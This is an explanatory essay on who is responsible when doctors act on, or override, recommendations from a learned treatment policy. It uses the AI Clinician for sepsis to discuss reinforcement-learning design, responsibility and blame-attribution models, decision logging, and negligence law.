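# Human final authority over algorithmic recommendations, and the understanding needed to follow them

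## A person who decides and an algorithm that advises on a series of steps

In many lines of work, a computer program recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. Software suggests a drug dose to a hospital doctor, and a collision-warning system in a cockpit tells the pilot to climb. Power grid operators and caseworkers in public offices receive similar advice. The person has *final authority*, which is the recognised power and duty to accept, change or refuse the algorithm's recommendation before it takes effect. An *override* is a decision to do something other than what the algorithm recommended.

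The definition deliberately combines a power with a duty. Without the duty, a doctor could approve every dose without checking it. If she had the duty but not the power, she would be blamed for doses she could not change. The words "before it takes effect" exclude someone who can only interrupt a machine that is already acting.

Anyone who asks a person to make decisions with an algorithm's advice faces two questions: who is responsible for the result when the person follows a bad recommendation or rejects a good one, and what the person must know before acting on the advice. The questions are related, because someone who cannot judge a recommendation is poorly placed to take responsibility for the result. The second question is much harder when the advice is one step in a series, because the value of an action then depends partly on what people do afterwards.

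### Predictions, single recommendations and policies

Three kinds of output can look alike on a screen. One is a prediction of what is likely to happen, such as a patient's high risk of dying, with no recommended action. A 2022 editorial, *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, points out that a doctor may know a patient is at risk of death and still not know how to reduce the risk. *Precision medicine in sepsis* (Martin-Loeches and Zhang, 2026) likewise distinguishes predicting that a patient will deteriorate from predicting that a treatment will help.

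A one-off recommendation goes further and names an action, such as giving a litre of fluid now, based on an estimate of what that single action will do. Other recommendations come from a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation that may arise in a series of decisions. Its designers chose it for how the whole series turns out.

Tools for fluid treatment in sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, span this whole range. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) sorts them into tools that forecast how much fluid a patient will need, tools that estimate how the patient will respond to fluid, and tools that learn a policy for a sequence of decisions. One early forecasting model, built on data from 3,014 patients, predicted fluid needs on the second day in intensive care with 77.8 per cent accuracy. Such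 a forecast may help with planning, but it doesn't show whether a given patient would do better with less fluid.

A series of decisions is harder than a single choice because each action changes the situation in which the next must be chosen. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor deciding whether and when to start antibiotics, fluids, blood-pressure drugs and mechanical ventilation. Every choice affects the patient's later health and which treatments remain available. Statisticians have an older name for a plan that guides such a series of choices, the *dynamic treatment regime*. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a sequence of decision rules, one for each stage of treatment, that take account of how the patient has changed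 and what the patient has already received.

### State, action, reward and value

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that learn a policy from the rewards that followed earlier actions. Most of the theory relies on five terms.

The *state*, written s, is the description of the situation that the policy receives at each step. An *action*, a, is one of the options open in that state. The *reward*, r, is a number that the designers attach to what happens, and the policy is built to make the total over the whole series as large as possible. The policy itself, π, turns a state into an action, so π(s) is what the algorithm recommends in s. The *value* of an action is the total reward expected if someone takes that action now and then follows a stated policy at every later step:

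Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. *ABC’S of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, explains that a factor near 1 favours long-term results such as survival, while a factor near 0 favours quick ones such as improved blood pressure.

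Nobody could compare all possible courses of treatment one by one. With 25 options at each of 18 steps there are about 10²⁵ of them. The methods get round this by writing the value of an action in terms of the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ Q(s′, π(s′))]

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s′) is the reward for arriving there, and the sum runs over all possible next states. No reward is added after a series ends. The computer starts with an arbitrary policy, calculates its values, changes the policy to choose the action with the highest value in each state, and repeats these steps until no change improves the policy.

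The phrase "and then follows a stated policy" means that the value behind a recommendation depends on everything the policy would have people do later, as well as on the action itself. Suppose action A leads to a state worth 80 points if the doctor starts a second drug at the next step, as the policy will recommend, but only 20 if she does not. Action B leads to a state worth 50 either way. The policy recommends A, but B is the better first step for a doctor who already knows that she will refuse the second drug.

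The reward deserves the same suspicion, because designers choose it and the policy is optimized for whatever it measures. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a reward based only on reaching blood-pressure targets may produce a policy that gives harmful amounts of the drugs that raise blood pressure.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical system of this type is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018. It advises on treating sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to infection. Blood pressure can fall so far that the organs no longer receive enough blood. Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the college's own announcement, describes the two treatments: extra fluid, usually a salt solution through a drip, and *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten the blood vessels.

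Doctors disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the traditional routine as aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and starting vasopressors if the shock persists. Doctors have since come to doubt that a single pressure target suits everyone. This makes sepsis an attractive case for a learned policy, but it also makes the policy difficult to supervise, because doctors have no agreed right answer to check a dose against.

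The developers used records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They divided each record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and described the patient at each step by 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and treatment received. A clustering program then grouped similar descriptions into 750 states. The developers added two final states, death and discharge.

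They defined the actions by dividing each treatment into five bands. The first was "none", and the other four were quartiles of the doses that doctors had given.

| Band | Fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Five bands of fluid combined with five of vasopressor make 25 actions, so with 750 states the policy is based on at most 750 × 25 = 18,750 values. The developers estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each action had led from one state to another, and excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The policy can therefore recommend only treatments that doctors had used fairly often in a given state.

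Each patient's series ended with a reward of plus 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and minus 100 if not. Without discounting, a value of 60 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of survival, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The developers set the discount factor γ at 0.99, so an outcome 18 steps (three days) away still counts for about 83 per cent as much as an immediate one.

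When applied to records from other American hospitals, the resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than doctors had given. Patients there had received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time and would have received them 30 per cent of the time under the policy. Deaths were fewest among patients whose doses happened to match the policy's, though Martin-Loeches and Zhang object that this association does not show that following the policy improves the outcome.

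In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, including three of the original developers, called the 2018 version a proof of concept that was not meant for use as it stood. They also changed the reward, because rewarding survival alone did not directly penalise recognised hazards, such as leaving a patient with very low blood pressure almost untreated. They subtracted 30 points whenever a decision fell into one of four dangerous patterns, then retrained the policy.

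Researchers have applied the same general design to other decisions. A 2025 study, OVISS, used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start one particular vasopressor. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a policy for steroid doses with 24-hour steps. Both studies again relied on past records. In 2026, Martin-Loeches and Zhang still held that doctors should use AI to guide treatment choices only within clinical trials.

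### What the state leaves out

The equations above rely on the *Markov assumption* that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the patient reached that state. Two patients may have the same readings at noon even though one has been recovering since dawn and the other has been getting worse. If the readings put both in the same state, both get the same recommendation.

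Designers can reduce this problem by including some history in the state. The AI Clinician's 48 variables included the patient's running fluid balance but left out the rest of the past. Habli and colleagues note that because the calculation ignores earlier states, it may recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which goes against usual practice. Gottesman and colleagues point out that nobody would expect a clinician to choose a vasopressor dose well without knowing about the patient's heart disease and the last 24 hours, and that an algorithm is no better placed to do so.

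The developers tested part of the assumption. If the process has no memory, the chance of leaving a state should not depend on how long the patient has been in it, and the data fitted that pattern in virtually all states. This supports the assumption about length of stay, but does not show whether recovering and deteriorating patients in the same state go on to the same states next.

A second gap is that some facts never enter the record. For example, patients lose fluid through the skin and the breath, and no device logs it. Habli and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which the software suggests more fluid while the doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged. The AI Clinician's list of actions does not include diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, so the most it can recommend for such a patient is to give no more. By contrast, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a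 study of decision support for sepsis, counts diuretics among the three main treatments it considers.

### One recommendation as the doctor meets it

Suppose a woman with pneumonia and septic shock has been in intensive care since midnight. She and her doses are invented, but the AI Clinician uses the procedure described here. At eight in the morning, the software collects the readings of the past four hours, averaging some, such as heart rate, and adding up others, such as urine output. It then assigns her to whichever of the 750 groups has an average patient closest to these results. The policy has one action for that group, say band 3 for both treatments. The software converts each band to the median dose within it, perhaps 25 millilitres of fluid an hour and 0.14 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute.

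*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors saw recommendations of this kind on a screen designed to resemble a British hospital record. The screen showed a table of fixed facts such as age and weight, an interactive graph, and a larger table of measurements that changed over time. The two recommended doses appeared as text, with no range or indication of confidence. In some trials the doctor also saw the five variables on which the patient came closest to the average of her group. These variables help explain why the software placed the patient in that group, but not why the dose suits the group.

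When the advice appears is also a choice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and recommendations they had written themselves. Each doctor examined the patient and named two doses, then saw the advice and named two doses again. This order gives the doctor a judgement of her own to compare with the algorithm's.

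Suppose the doctor in the invented case had meant to give 100 millilitres an hour and less vasopressor. She can accept the recommendation, choose doses in between, or refuse it. She may have reasons that the software lacks, such as a blood result odd enough to make her suspect a faulty sample, or a bleed around the brain, for which doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose. Whatever she did at eight, the software will assign the patient to a state again at noon and base a new recommendation on it. It will not indicate whether the eight o'clock advice still made sense once she had departed from it.

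The clinician has authority over the two doses, but other people chose the 750 groups, the dose bands and 90-day survival as the thing to maximise before the patient arrived. Habli and colleagues observe that the clinician makes the final decision but cannot directly change how the system reaches its recommendation, or be sure that its conclusions reflect her clinical intentions.

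## Deciding who answers for the outcome

Suppose the doctor in the invented case accepts the doses that the software recommends at eight o'clock, and they harm the patient. She made the last decision, but other people grouped the patients, chose the reward and brought the software to her ward. *Check the box!*, a study of automated advice in recruitment, distinguishes accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision, from responsibility, which is closer to the duty to do a task. Habli and colleagues use the two words interchangeably in their moral sense but separate them from legal liability, which has its own rules. A person can be morally to blame without being legally liable, or the reverse.

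### Control and understanding

Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she has enough control over it (the *control condition*) and enough understanding of it and its likely consequences (the *epistemic condition*). Habli and colleagues, who trace both conditions back to Aristotle, add that people are not excused if they lost control through recklessness or were ignorant through negligence. For example, a doctor who skipped the training on the software cannot excuse herself by saying she did not understand it.

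The doctor meets both conditions for the choice to accept or refuse a dose, because she knows that she is approving it and she can say no. But she does not control the calculation behind the dose and understands little of it, and a heavy workload may leave her little time to question the result. The uncertainty is greater in medicine because nurses adjust treatment minute by minute within a doctor's general plan, and best practice keeps changing.

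The developers controlled the design, but they made their choices in advance and for patients in general. Habli and colleagues argue that nobody could have written out the full clinical purpose beforehand. The developers may also be unable to explain why the system made a particular recommendation.

A safety engineer's main product is the *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Once doctors start using the system, their habits change, and the setting may no longer match the one the safety case describes. The engineer then has trouble estimating the real risk to patients (a gap in understanding) and reducing it (a gap in control).

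Habli and colleagues say less about the hospital, but the same conditions apply to it. Managers decide whether to install the software, which patients it is used for, how much training doctors get and how many patients each doctor has. Managers, and mostly not doctors, therefore control how much time there is for checking. They can also see patterns that no single doctor sees, such as a whole ward repeatedly rejecting the advice for one type of patient. If a hospital never looks at its own records, its ignorance is negligent and does not excuse it.

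Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for being accountable for the system's decisions. Each person may still meet those conditions in part, and a hospital could help them do so more fully by giving doctors more time or engineers better data.

### Can the doctor check the advice and still gain from it?

Habli and colleagues argue that calling the software "only advisory" does not settle who is responsible, because it leaves the doctor with two bad options. She can take the time to work out her own view of the right doses, in which case the software adds little, or she can accept its doses blindly, which weakens the control and understanding on which her responsibility rests.

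The first half of this dilemma is too strong. If a doctor and a software program each choose correctly between two treatments 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). When they agree, they will be right 94 per cent of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68), so a second opinion is worth having even for a doctor who has already made up her mind. When they disagree, in the other 32 per cent of cases, each is right half the time.

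*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point without the arithmetic. A doctor who decides first and then compares her decision with the software's avoids the problem only when they agree. A disagreement returns her to the original dilemma. Agreement is also weaker evidence than the 94 per cent figure suggests if their mistakes are related, as they may be when the software learned from doctors' past prescriptions or when both rely on the same faulty blood result.

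She could instead check only for things about this patient that the software could not have accounted for, such as visible fluid overload, a suspect sample or a bleed around the brain, without recalculating the dose. This takes less time than forming a full view and focuses her effort where she has information of her own. It will not catch a dose that is wrong for reasons hidden inside the software's policy.

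For those errors she has to rely on evidence about the software's performance. Doctors already do this with automated readings of heart tracings, which also work in ways they cannot inspect. On this view, the epistemic condition requires only that she have good grounds for thinking that the policy's doses help patients like this one, not that she know why it chose this dose. A sound safety case could provide those grounds. This reply is good in principle, but it depends on the quality of the testing, and the 2018 AI Clinician had been tested only on past records. Such software also differs from the knowledgeable colleague to whom some writers compare it, because a doctor can question a colleague, and the colleague also answers for the advice.

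Lawton and colleagues would rather change what the software produces. In their diabetes example, it would predict blood results and heart attack risk under each treatment, and the doctor and patient would choose the treatment. They argue that doctors would accept liability more readily for decisions they understood, though the redesign would not remove that liability. With a learned policy, each prediction would also have to be labelled with the later treatment it assumes.

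### Full responsibility, a gap, or a share for each

One position is that the person with the last word is fully responsible. Its defenders often start from the claim that an algorithm is only a tool. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reports that scholars who take this view attribute a tool's behaviour to the intentions of both its users and its designers, so the claim does not by itself single out the user. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* summarises a more specific argument by the philosopher Nyholm, that people should answer for what a machine does because they set its goals and then initiate, supervise and manage its actions. This argument supports holding one person responsible when that person both sets the goal and supervises. In intensive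 care, developers set the goal of 90-day survival and a doctor supervises the doses, so by Nyholm's argument both should answer for the outcome.

Someone can also volunteer to answer for the outcome. Lima and colleagues describe a proposal that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for an automated weapon, and they note that some makers of self-driving cars have promised to bear responsibility for crashes. With a promise like this, an injured patient knows whom to turn to, but the volunteer has no more control over the dose than before.

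Matthias argued in 2004 that some machines create a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. If a machine keeps learning after release, its makers cannot predict what it will do, and its operator cannot control it closely enough. The argument is weaker for a policy that stays fixed after training. The AI Clinician has 750 states for living patients and recommends one action in each, so its developers could list every possible recommendation before a hospital uses it. They would still not know how each patient would respond, but doctors face that uncertainty with every drug they prescribe.

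If no one person meets the conditions in full and several meet them in part, it is natural to conclude that they share responsibility. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, divide it between the analyst, who builds rules for the general case, and the decision-maker, who knows from experience where such rules fail. They also warn that nobody may take on some problems because each side believes they belong to the other. With the waterlogged patient, the developers may expect any doctor to notice the swelling, while the doctor may assume that software that tracks fluid balance has already allowed for it. Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible for a shared task, makes this worse, and *Check the box!* notes that it also occurs when people share a task with an automatic system. Shared responsibility therefore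 needs a written list that names one person or team for each known hazard.

In practice, people may not be blamed in proportion to their share of responsibility. Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Lawton and colleagues use *liability sink* for the legal version, in which the doctor draws legal blame away from those who designed, bought and approved the software. They compare this to driver assistance. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot had handed back control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful, yet in a country such as Britain the driver would probably still be liable.

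Surveys of public opinion suggest the same. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* asked people to rate the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer from 0 to 100, and its title states the main result. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They judged the other parties connected with the system more harshly when it was autonomous. Adding a supervisor may therefore shift blame from the system's makers to the supervisor, even if she cannot prevent the harm.

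Doctors seem to expect this. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), practising doctors used six versions of a simulated AI tool in mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. The doctors and the actors agreed that the doctor would be liable whatever happened. This is evidence of what people expect, not of what courts do, and it comes from the same group that coined "liability sink".

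Explanations could worsen the problem by drawing attention away from the developers. Lima and colleagues argue that software which gives reasons after the event may seem to deserve blame itself, and that patients who receive those reasons may seem to have had control they never had.

Shared responsibility fits the sepsis case best of these positions. The doctor answers fully for what she could see and refuse, the developers for the reward and the state, and the hospital for the conditions in which she had to check the recommendation.

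### Measuring how much of the decision was the person's

Two groups of researchers have tried to put numbers on the shares. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties that an organisation gives someone, from *causal responsibility*, her actual influence on what happens. They measure the second with information theory. When a person has the last word, the formula is

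Responsibility = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the system's output. H(X), the *entropy* of X, measures how uncertain an observer is about the action before learning the recommendation. It equals −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible action. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns the recommendation. The ratio H(X | Y) / H(X) is 0 if the recommendation always determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated.

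Suppose the software recommends more fluid in half the cases and less in the other half, and a doctor follows it nine times out of ten either way. If we don't know the recommendation, her action is as hard to guess as a coin toss, so the uncertainty about it, H(X), is 1 bit. If we do know it, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. By this measure she contributes 47 per cent, although she departs from the advice in only one case in ten.

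The formula does not distinguish good departures from bad ones. A doctor who carefully checked every dose and found each one right would score 0, and one who tossed a coin would score 1. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their theoretical results by assuming a rational person who knows how good the system is and departs from it only when her own information justifies doing so. The score also describes the action taken, not what happened to the patient afterwards.

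They applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets, with an operator who can approve or refuse each attack. The operator's share depended most on how well the operator and the machine could each tell targets from other objects, which they express as a *sensitivity*. When the machine's sensitivity was more than double the operator's, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent, and at more than three times it was close to zero. The share rose again, to 40 or 50 per cent, when the operator and the designers weighed the possible errors very differently. A doctor who cares about disability as well as survival might depart from a survival-only policy for a similar reason.

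Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared these predictions with behaviour in two laboratory experiments. In one, sixty students played factory inspectors judging from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green signal showed an automatic classifier's verdict. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half the students and harder for the other half. Every student worked with two classifiers, one right 87 per cent of the time and the other 69 per cent.

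| Person | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close except when students who were weak inspectors had an accurate classifier. These students contributed almost four times as much as they should have, which made their decisions worse. Together with the classifier they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone, so they would have done better to follow its signal every time. A person can therefore contribute a lot to decisions without supervising the classifier well.

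This matters for the checking dilemma, because an independent opinion improves the result only if the person has information or skill that the system lacks and gives it the right weight. However, the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a doctor in intensive care may wait days to find out and even then cannot tell which dose made the difference. The model also does not account for change over time, so it suits separate judgements better than one patient's treatment over three days.

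### Dividing an avoidable harm

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) ask how much better the result would have been if some of those involved had acted differently. They use the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning, but with several agents acting at each step. The loss to be divided among the agents is the difference between the total reward expected under the best joint policy and that expected under the policies they actually followed.

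One way to divide responsibility for the outcome is the *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory. It is based on how much each correction would improve the result if the agents' policies were corrected one at a time. Because each improvement depends on the order of the corrections, the method averages over all possible orders.

In a hypothetical group of patients, the risk of harm was 40 per cent under the advice and decisions they received. Better advice alone, with doctors responding to it as they usually do, would have cut the risk to 10 per cent. Better human decisions alone would have cut it to 15 per cent, and both together to 5 per cent. The avoidable risk is therefore 35 percentage points.

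- Correct the advice first and the risk falls by 30 points, from 40 to 10. Correcting the human decisions then removes 5 more.
- Correct the human decisions first and the risk falls by 25 points, from 40 to 15. Correcting the advice then removes 10 more.

The advice gets the average of 30 and 10, which is 20 points. The person gets the average of 5 and 25, which is 15. The shares add up to 35.

Other methods assign responsibility differently. The simplest holds each side responsible for the full improvement it could have made alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a method called *average participation*. It takes every group of agents that could have improved the result, splits that group's improvement equally among the members who make a difference, and averages over the groups.

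| Method | Advice | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement each could make alone | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Average participation | 15.8 | 14.2 | 30 |

The first method assigns 55 points of blame for a loss of 35. The Shapley value divides the loss exactly, but it can assign less blame to an agent that overrides less well, which matters for anyone who can override a machine. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated two agents steering one figure across a grid, where one agent could override the other's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent planned with an estimate of how often its partner made mistakes. Its Shapley share was not lowest when that estimate was correct, so a wrong estimate could have reduced its blame while making its overrides worse. A hospital that rated doctors by Shapley shares might therefore penalise some of them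 for improving their overrides.

Average participation reduces this problem but leaves 5 of the 35 points unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can at once divide the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, assign nothing to those who contributed nothing, and never increase an agent's share when that agent improves the result.

All these figures describe causal contribution, although the researchers call them "blame". The 15 points measure how much the risk would have fallen, on average, with better human decisions. We cannot tell from them whether a doctor could have known which decisions were better, or whether she had time to make them. Suppose investigators find that she had two minutes per patient, and that the best decisions possible in that time would have cut the risk only to 30 per cent. If the other figures stay the same, her share falls to 7.5 points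 and the advice's share rises to 27.5, because the investigators are now judging the same conduct against a different standard.

Investigators still have to divide the points assigned to the advice among the developers, the safety engineers and the hospital, and ask what control and understanding each of them had. If the advice received a large share of the points, that is a reason to begin this inquiry.

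### One patient's case

The Shapley example concerns average risk, but an inquiry into one death has to establish which decisions caused it. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a given action. This is hard to apply to a series of decisions, because a different action at eight o'clock would have changed what the doctor saw at noon. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) therefore includes in the analysis the information that each agent had when it acted. In a test on a card game, correcting for what the players knew changed their degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method.

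Several causal models can fit the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. If one patient in five dies after a certain dose, an inquiry cannot determine from that figure alone whether a patient who died would have survived a different dose.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, calculate an agent's degree of responsibility as the number of its own actions in the cause, divided by the number of actions that would have had to change to avert the harm. If a doctor and a nurse each made a decision at the same moment, and only changing both would have prevented the harm, each has a degree of one half. In their experiments, when the circumstances behind the decisions could not be reconstructed exactly, even unlimited computing power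 sometimes failed to approximate these degrees well. In 2021 simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that relying on a best guess about how agents behave usually led to too much blame, and that the excess grew with uncertainty about their behavior.

### What to record at each decision

Better records can preserve what the software received, what the doctor saw and what she did, but not the chance events and unmeasured facts about the patient that also affect the outcome. For the eight o'clock decision in the invented case, a useful entry would contain the following.

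| Item | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| State | Readings from 04:00 to 08:00, the patient group chosen, and the screen as the doctor saw it | Did the software have the right facts, and could she see them? |
| Advice | Fluid at 25 mL an hour, vasopressor at 0.14 µg per kg per minute | What did the policy recommend? |
| Action taken | Fluid at 60 mL an hour, vasopressor at 0.10 µg per kg per minute | Did she accept, adjust or refuse the advice? |
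| Time | Advice at 08:04, decision at 08:06, pumps changed at 08:20 | How long did she have, and when did the treatment change? |
| Reason | "Blood result looks wrong, repeat sent" | What did she know and believe? |
| Policy version | Version number and date of last retraining | Which policy should investigators run again? |

The version matters because developers change policies, as the AI Clinician's developers did when they added penalties for dangerous doses. Without it, investigators might feed the old readings into a newer policy and get a recommendation that the doctor never saw. The action should be recorded from the pumps as well as the prescription, since nurses adjust treatment between a doctor's decisions.

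Doctors should record their reasons before they know the outcome, because accounts written afterward tend to fit what happened. They should also give reasons for accepting recommendations, at least in a sample of cases. Otherwise reviewers cannot tell from the log whether a doctor checked the advice and agreed or accepted it without checking, and a form that appears only after a refusal adds to the work of overriding. If the doctor names her own doses before seeing the advice, as in the simulated-ward study by Festor and colleagues, the hospital should keep those too, because they are the most direct evidence of what the advice changed.

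The entries must also link one step to the next. Anyone investigating the noon decision needs to know that the doctor gave more fluid at eight than the policy recommended, because the policy chose its eight o'clock doses assuming that doctors would follow it afterwards. Habli and colleagues want hospitals to collect such data routinely, before anyone is harmed. The data would be used to learn how doctors, patients and software adapt to one another, and to update the safety case from actual practice.

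## What the law asks of the person who decides, the employer and the maker

If the doses chosen at eight o'clock harm the patient, her family may have claims against the doctor, the hospital and the company that made the software. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that experts see few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability. No appellate court in Britain, the EU or the United States is known to have ruled on whether a doctor was negligent to follow, or to refuse, a dose recommended by a learned policy. Lawyers have to reason from older rules and a handful of new statutes on automated advice.

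### The doctor and the standard of care

A negligence claim has four parts: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor fell below the standard of care, this caused the injury, and the law compensates that kind of injury. Nobody is likely to dispute the duty in intensive care, so the argument is about whether the doctor fell below the standard and whether that caused the injury.

American states word the standard in different ways, but most compare the doctor with a competent doctor in the same speciality who has the same resources. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the English standard, which comes from two cases. In *Bolam* (1957), doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and he was badly injured. The court did not find them negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted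 what they had done. *Bolitho* (1997) added that a judge can reject an accepted practice if it has no logical basis.

Both countries' tests apply to the dose she gave, whatever the software recommended. So her position if the patient comes to harm is roughly as follows.

| Software's dose | What the doctor does | Her likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Within accepted practice | Follows it | Strong defence |
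| Within accepted practice | Refuses it and gives a dose outside accepted practice | Weak, unless she had a good reason |
| Outside accepted practice | Follows it | Weak, because the advice alone probably does not excuse her |
| Outside accepted practice | Refuses it and gives a dose within accepted practice | Strong defence for now |

A cautious doctor would use the software only to confirm what she already meant to do, which wastes any advice that is better than current practice. This incentive is weaker in sepsis, where many different doses have respectable support. Even so, not every dose in the AI Clinician's table is defensible, because a treatment could enter the policy after only a handful of recorded uses, which may reflect unusual patients or mistakes.

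The last row of the table could change. Berz quotes Froomkin and colleagues, who expect malpractice law to require the use of machines that are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. She disagrees, arguing that a doctor has a duty to use or rely on AI only when the doctor's institution has endorsed it and the doctor has enough information to make an informed judgement about the individual patient. Better average results are not enough to create that duty, because negligence depends on what a person could reasonably understand and act on at the time. A machine with better average results can also do worse for a minority of patients.

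Official endorsement of the software would matter a good deal in practice, because English judges rely on clinical guidelines and a doctor who departs from an established protocol without explaining why risks a finding of breach. If a hospital wrote the software into its sepsis protocol, the short reason a doctor records for refusing its recommendation could become her main evidence. The protocol would not protect her if she followed a dose she had good reason to think was based on a faulty blood sample.

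### How lay people judge the doctor

In the United States a jury may decide whether a doctor met the standard of care, so researchers have tested how lay people react to AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently if she accepted it. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in a similar way. Participants also found it fairly reasonable to follow non-standard advice, although malpractice doctrine would probably count against a doctor who did.

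In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient. Some read that an AI system had flagged the abnormality, and others that it had missed it too. Bettelheim reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient over the bleed and 78.7 per cent over the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, the shares were 50.0 and 63.5 per cent, according to *AI Radiology Reduces Errors and Transparency Reduces Lawsuits*, a post by AZmed, a company that sells such software.

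Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that a radiologist who misses something AI correctly found could be worse off than one who missed it without AI. He also worries that doctors will protect themselves by ordering unnecessary scans.

According to AZmed, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent when they learned that half of the system's alerts were false alarms. A hospital could work out what share of a scan-reading system's alerts are false alarms, because later tests usually show whether there was a bleed. No one can count a dosing policy's wrong recommendations in the same way, because we can't observe what would have happened to the same patient on another dose.

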